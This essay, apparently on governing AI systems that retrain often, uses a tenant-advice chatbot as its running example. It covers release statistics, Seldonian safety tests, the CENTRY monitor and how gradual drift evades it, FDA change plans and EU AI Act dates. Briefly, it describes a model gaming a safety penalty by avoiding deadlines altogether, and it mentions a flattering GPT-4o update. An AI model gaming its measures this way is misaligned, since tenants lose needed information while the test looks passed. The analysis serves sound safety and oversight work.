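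Staged release limits harm only if the developer waits before widening each release, which conflicts with frequent updates. A developer that widens each release after one day at 1% has seen only 10,000 conversations. Even if none of them showed harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (the 95% upper limit by the rule of three). If the developer also trains nightly, it will have released about 70 more versions by the time the 50th case is discovered.

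Better detection reduces harm at any scale. If the firm checks every stated deadline automatically, it can detect a fault after a handful of errors instead of 50 complaints. After that, the harm depends mostly on how long the fault takes to reverse. In the full release above, 100 more cases occur if the reversal takes a day, and about four if it takes an hour. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back its flattering GPT-4o update. A developer can reverse a fault faster by letting the engineer on duty switch to the agreed fallback version without a meeting.

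After a rollback, the firm still has to contact any tenant whose letter gives the wrong date, and it must do so before the real deadline passes. To do this, it needs a record of who received which date from which checkpoint. Keeping that record can conflict with deleting conversations early to protect privacy. One compromise is to keep only a contact address, the stated deadline and the checkpoint number, and to delete them once the case is over.

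### An algorithm that can return nothing

A developer can also make a safety test part of the training procedure. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019) describe how in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call such procedures Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The developer defines a measure of harm, sets a limit on it and chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model that exceeds the limit. A typical algorithm then takes four steps:

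1. It splits the available data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a candidate model that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's harm, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The safety test needs fresh data because the algorithm chose the candidate partly for looking safe on the data it had already used. Thomas and colleagues tried using the approach to predict students' grades without favouring men or women, and to set insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes.

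To see how strict the test can be, suppose a lawyer scores 5,000 of a candidate chatbot's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the tenant would lose her home). The limit on average harm is 0.02, δ is 5%, and the average score is 0.005. A bound that is valid for any independent scores between 0 and 1 adds this margin:

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n) = √(3.0 / 10,000) ≈ 0.017

The upper bound is therefore about 0.022, and the algorithm returns nothing, although the average score was only a quarter of the limit. A common approximation also accounts for how much the scores vary. If their standard deviation is 0.07, the approximation adds only 0.0016 to the average, and the candidate passes easily. With a limit of 0.01 and the same average score, the strict test would need about 60,000 scores to pass the candidate, while the approximation would need about 530.

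*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the method, calls algorithms that use such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". They keep the probability of undesirable behaviour below or roughly equal to δ. Strict Seldonian algorithms guarantee that it doesn't exceed δ, but they tend to need impractical amounts of data. The paper also mentions a weaker standard, under which nobody could use the same data to show with high confidence that a model discriminates too much. A firm could meet that standard by collecting hardly any data, so tenants should find it less reassuring than a court would.

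The guarantee covers only the harm that the developer has defined and measured. For the tenant chatbot, a lawyer's scores would be a much better measure than star ratings, but they would not include the court's waiting list. The guarantee also assumes that future conversations resemble those in the safety test, which will not be true if the law changes, the charity opens in another city, or tenants learn to exaggerate.

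When the algorithm runs every night, a 5% risk each time adds up over a year, so the firm has to divide δ among the versions, as with the rule of three. The firm also needs a fallback for whenever the algorithm returns nothing. Yesterday's checkpoint is a sensible choice while it remains safe, but if a new law has made its answers wrong, the firm needs to send tenants to the telephone advice line instead.

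### Can a monitor estimate risk continuously?

Tests before release could matter less if software could track risk during use. Several recent monitors raise an alarm when signs of harm exceed a threshold. Among those that Banerjee and Raju (2026) review in *CENTRY*, one combines many labels produced by a model with a small set of correct ones, and mathematically limits the rate of false alarms. The tenant chatbot's firm could use this monitor to get more out of a lawyer's limited time.

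Banerjee and Raju want a monitor that also infers where a risk comes from and acts on it. Their proposal, CENTRY, predicts how an AI system will respond and compares the prediction with the actual response. It then estimates separate risk ratings for the system's data, hardware and model. If a rating exceeds its budget, CENTRY changes that component, and it keeps updating its own predictions from what it observes. It measures how unexpected a response was as follows:

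surprise = −ln(probability that the monitor gave to the response)

The worked example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, the assistant replies confidently, cites no source and doesn't advise a review. CENTRY had given this kind of reply a probability of 4%, so the surprise is −ln(0.04) ≈ 3.2, above the threshold of 2.5. CENTRY rates the risk from the data at 0.977, against a budget of 0.3, and its other two risk ratings are low. It therefore disables an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. With these changes, the predicted risk from the data falls to 0.02.

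Banerjee and Raju assumed all of these numbers to illustrate the calculation. They have not tested CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or benchmark datasets. They provide a long series of proofs, each with stated conditions, some of them demanding. For instance, the limit on how long CENTRY takes to detect a rise in risk assumes that its model already contains the correct size of the change from the moment it happens, which a firm that needs an alarm is unlikely to know.

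The limit on false alarms holds under more realistic conditions but may be too high for a busy service. If the threshold is three standard deviations above the normal rating, at most about 0.56% of checks raise a false alarm. A million checks a day could still produce more than 5,000 false alarms.

A monitor that looks for surprising answers can also miss gradual drift. Suppose six in ten of the tenant chatbot's answers about repairs already recommend withholding rent. Once the monitor has adapted to this rate, one more such answer has a surprise of only −ln(0.6) ≈ 0.5. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that an expected response can be risky, and CENTRY calculates its ratings whether or not a response is surprising. But it infers them from the conversations, which do not include the court's later rulings, so the firm would have to supply records of what happened to tenants afterwards. CENTRY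 also represents human oversight only indirectly. If the charity's caseworkers stopped checking letters, the danger would rise without any change in the data, hardware or model.

Banerjee and Raju propose a sensible experiment, which is to deliberately degrade one component, such as the data, and check whether its rating rises while the others stay steady. Until somebody does this on a working system, CENTRY is a design for a monitor, and a firm has no experimental evidence to justify letting it replace a lawyer's checks.

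### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

Makers of medical devices normally need the FDA's permission before they make a significant change to a device on the market. Since the maker of a model that learns could need permission over and over, the FDA lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's current guidance for devices that use AI. *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar, explains the previous version, which has the same three-part structure. The last column below gives a hypothetical plan of this kind for the tenant chatbot, which the FDA does not regulate.

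| Part of the plan | Contents | For the tenant chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether it is automatic or manual, and whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites | Nightly changes to explanations, but none to the calculation of deadlines |
| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks set in advance | The number of test questions, the errors allowed and the engineer who can stop a release |
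| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together | Effects on tenants, on people in the training data and on the court |

The FDA gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. The plan for the system lets the maker retrain the model to work faster, as long as its accuracy at detecting cancers and at ruling them out stays above set levels. A retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate can go straight into use. If the maker wants the system to work with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan does not cover doses.

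The impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device rather than the previous version, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed.

The FDA says its recommendations also apply to devices that learn continuously and update themselves. It suggests setting boundaries on automatic updates and encourages makers to discuss them with the agency before applying. Plans should contain only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify. The agency also wants makers to update the labelling when they change a device, and to include a summary of its current performance, so that hospitals can find out what they are now using.

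These plans suit a device with a narrow purpose and agreed measures of accuracy. The developer of a general chatbot would struggle to list what next month's training will change, as OpenAI's trouble with goblins illustrates. The guidance covers generative AI but has no specific recommendations for it. Writing a plan would still make a developer decide which changes it will not make without a fresh review. The firm behind the tenant chatbot could write one voluntarily and have the charity and a housing lawyer approve it.

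### What European law requires, and when

The AI Act has a similar mechanism for high-risk systems. Under Article 43, a system needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, and changes that result from learning do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. Unlike under the American plans, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems carry out this assessment themselves, so a firm could write a permissive plan and approve it itself.

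Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Predictive policing software can create such a loop. Under Article 72, providers must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, they still need a monitoring system and a plan for it, but the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template. Instead, it must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

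Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, for example in hiring, education or credit | 2 December 2027 |
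| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt unless their designs later change significantly. A firm that released a high-risk model in November 2027 could therefore argue that nightly retraining had always been part of its design, so the design had not changed even if the model's behaviour had. Regulators may reject this argument, but if they accept it, the system could keep learning for years while remaining exempt.

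The tenant chatbot would probably not count as high-risk while it only gives advice, so its firm could comply with the Act without a change plan or a monitoring plan. A new prohibition applies whatever the risk category. Since 2 December 2026, a provider may not put an AI system on the European market if non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people are a foreseeable and reproducible result, unless it has reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must prevent such images and correct misuse that people observe or report. Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt, so the prohibition would cover a tool like Grok's image editor.

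### Events that should prompt a new assessment

A change plan covers the changes the developer intends to make, but many other events can make an assessment out of date, even when the software stays the same. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System*, an EU training text on data protection, gives the example of a university that starts teaching in Chinese. Its software for predicting students' results may then fail because it doesn't account for how well they know Chinese.

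An error rate that is tolerable at a thousand uses a day may also become unacceptable if use grows to a million. If the tenant chatbot gets 0.1% of its answers wrong, the charity's caseworkers can ring one affected tenant a day, but they cannot ring a thousand.

The firm should decide before release which events will trigger a reassessment:

- **A new setting:** the chatbot starts work in another city or language, or housing law changes.
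- **Growth:** use reaches ten times the level that the last assessment assumed.
- **A change in what the system learns from:** the firm alters the reward signal, memory, tools or underlying model.
- **Changes by others:** the charity trains the chatbot on its own notes, or stops checking letters.
- **An injury or a near miss:** a tenant misses a hearing, or a similar product fails elsewhere.
- **New knowledge:** researchers find a better way to extract private data or get round a safeguard.
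- **Measured drift:** wrong deadlines, court filings or another monitored figure crosses a set limit.
- **Time:** six months pass without any of these events.

The firm can't detect all of these events itself. Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them and tell the provider about serious incidents. The charity could accept a similar duty in its contract and promise to report changes in how its staff use the chatbot. The contract should also name a person at the firm who has to respond to these reports.

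During an assessment, the firm can pause training and keep the last approved checkpoint in use, unless the event has made that checkpoint unsafe. It can also change the service around the chatbot. In the training text's example, a university whose software works badly for students from unusual backgrounds makes their forecasts by hand. Similarly, the charity could send tenants from a new city to its telephone line for a month. *Operation and Monitoring of an AI System* warns against letting such a workaround replace the repair.

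### Harms that no number captures

Most of these methods require someone to define harm before software can count it. Wrong dates are easy to count, but it is harder to measure the shame Maria's brother feels when a stranger reads about his illness, or a tenant's sense that nobody at the charity will talk to her any more. CSIRO accepts that some ethical principles are hard to measure. Differential privacy can limit how much one record reveals, but its privacy parameter, ε, does not measure how much the disclosure would hurt.

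Measuring only some harms can make others worse. If the firm penalises the chatbot for giving wrong deadlines, it may learn to avoid mentioning deadlines, much as Cursor's model learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. The chatbot would then pass the safety test because it gave no wrong dates, while tenants missed their hearings. The firm should also count how many tenants leave the conversation knowing the correct date.

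One response is to put a rough number on everything, since managers may ignore a problem that does not appear in their figures. This is reasonable for something like trust, because a fall in tenants' ratings on the same survey question is informative even if the scale is arbitrary. It becomes dangerous when the firm adds the numbers together. A slightly quicker answer for 100,000 tenants could then outweigh the exposure of one man's medical history, even though he gains nothing from their convenience.

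A fixed rule protects him better. The firm could decide that a single confirmed leak of health information stops the training until somebody explains the leak, however good the other results are. For harms too varied for a rule, people have to read whole conversations. Two caseworkers might read 20 each week, with the tenants' permission, and write down anything that troubled them. They would miss rare problems and sometimes disagree, but they might notice that the chatbot had become curt with bereaved tenants, which no test had checked for.

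If the caseworkers need a week to decide whether a change in the chatbot's tone matters, a firm that updates it nightly will have replaced the version they were judging before they finish. For their objections to have any effect, the firm would have to update the chatbot no more than once a week, or let them pause the training while they decide.
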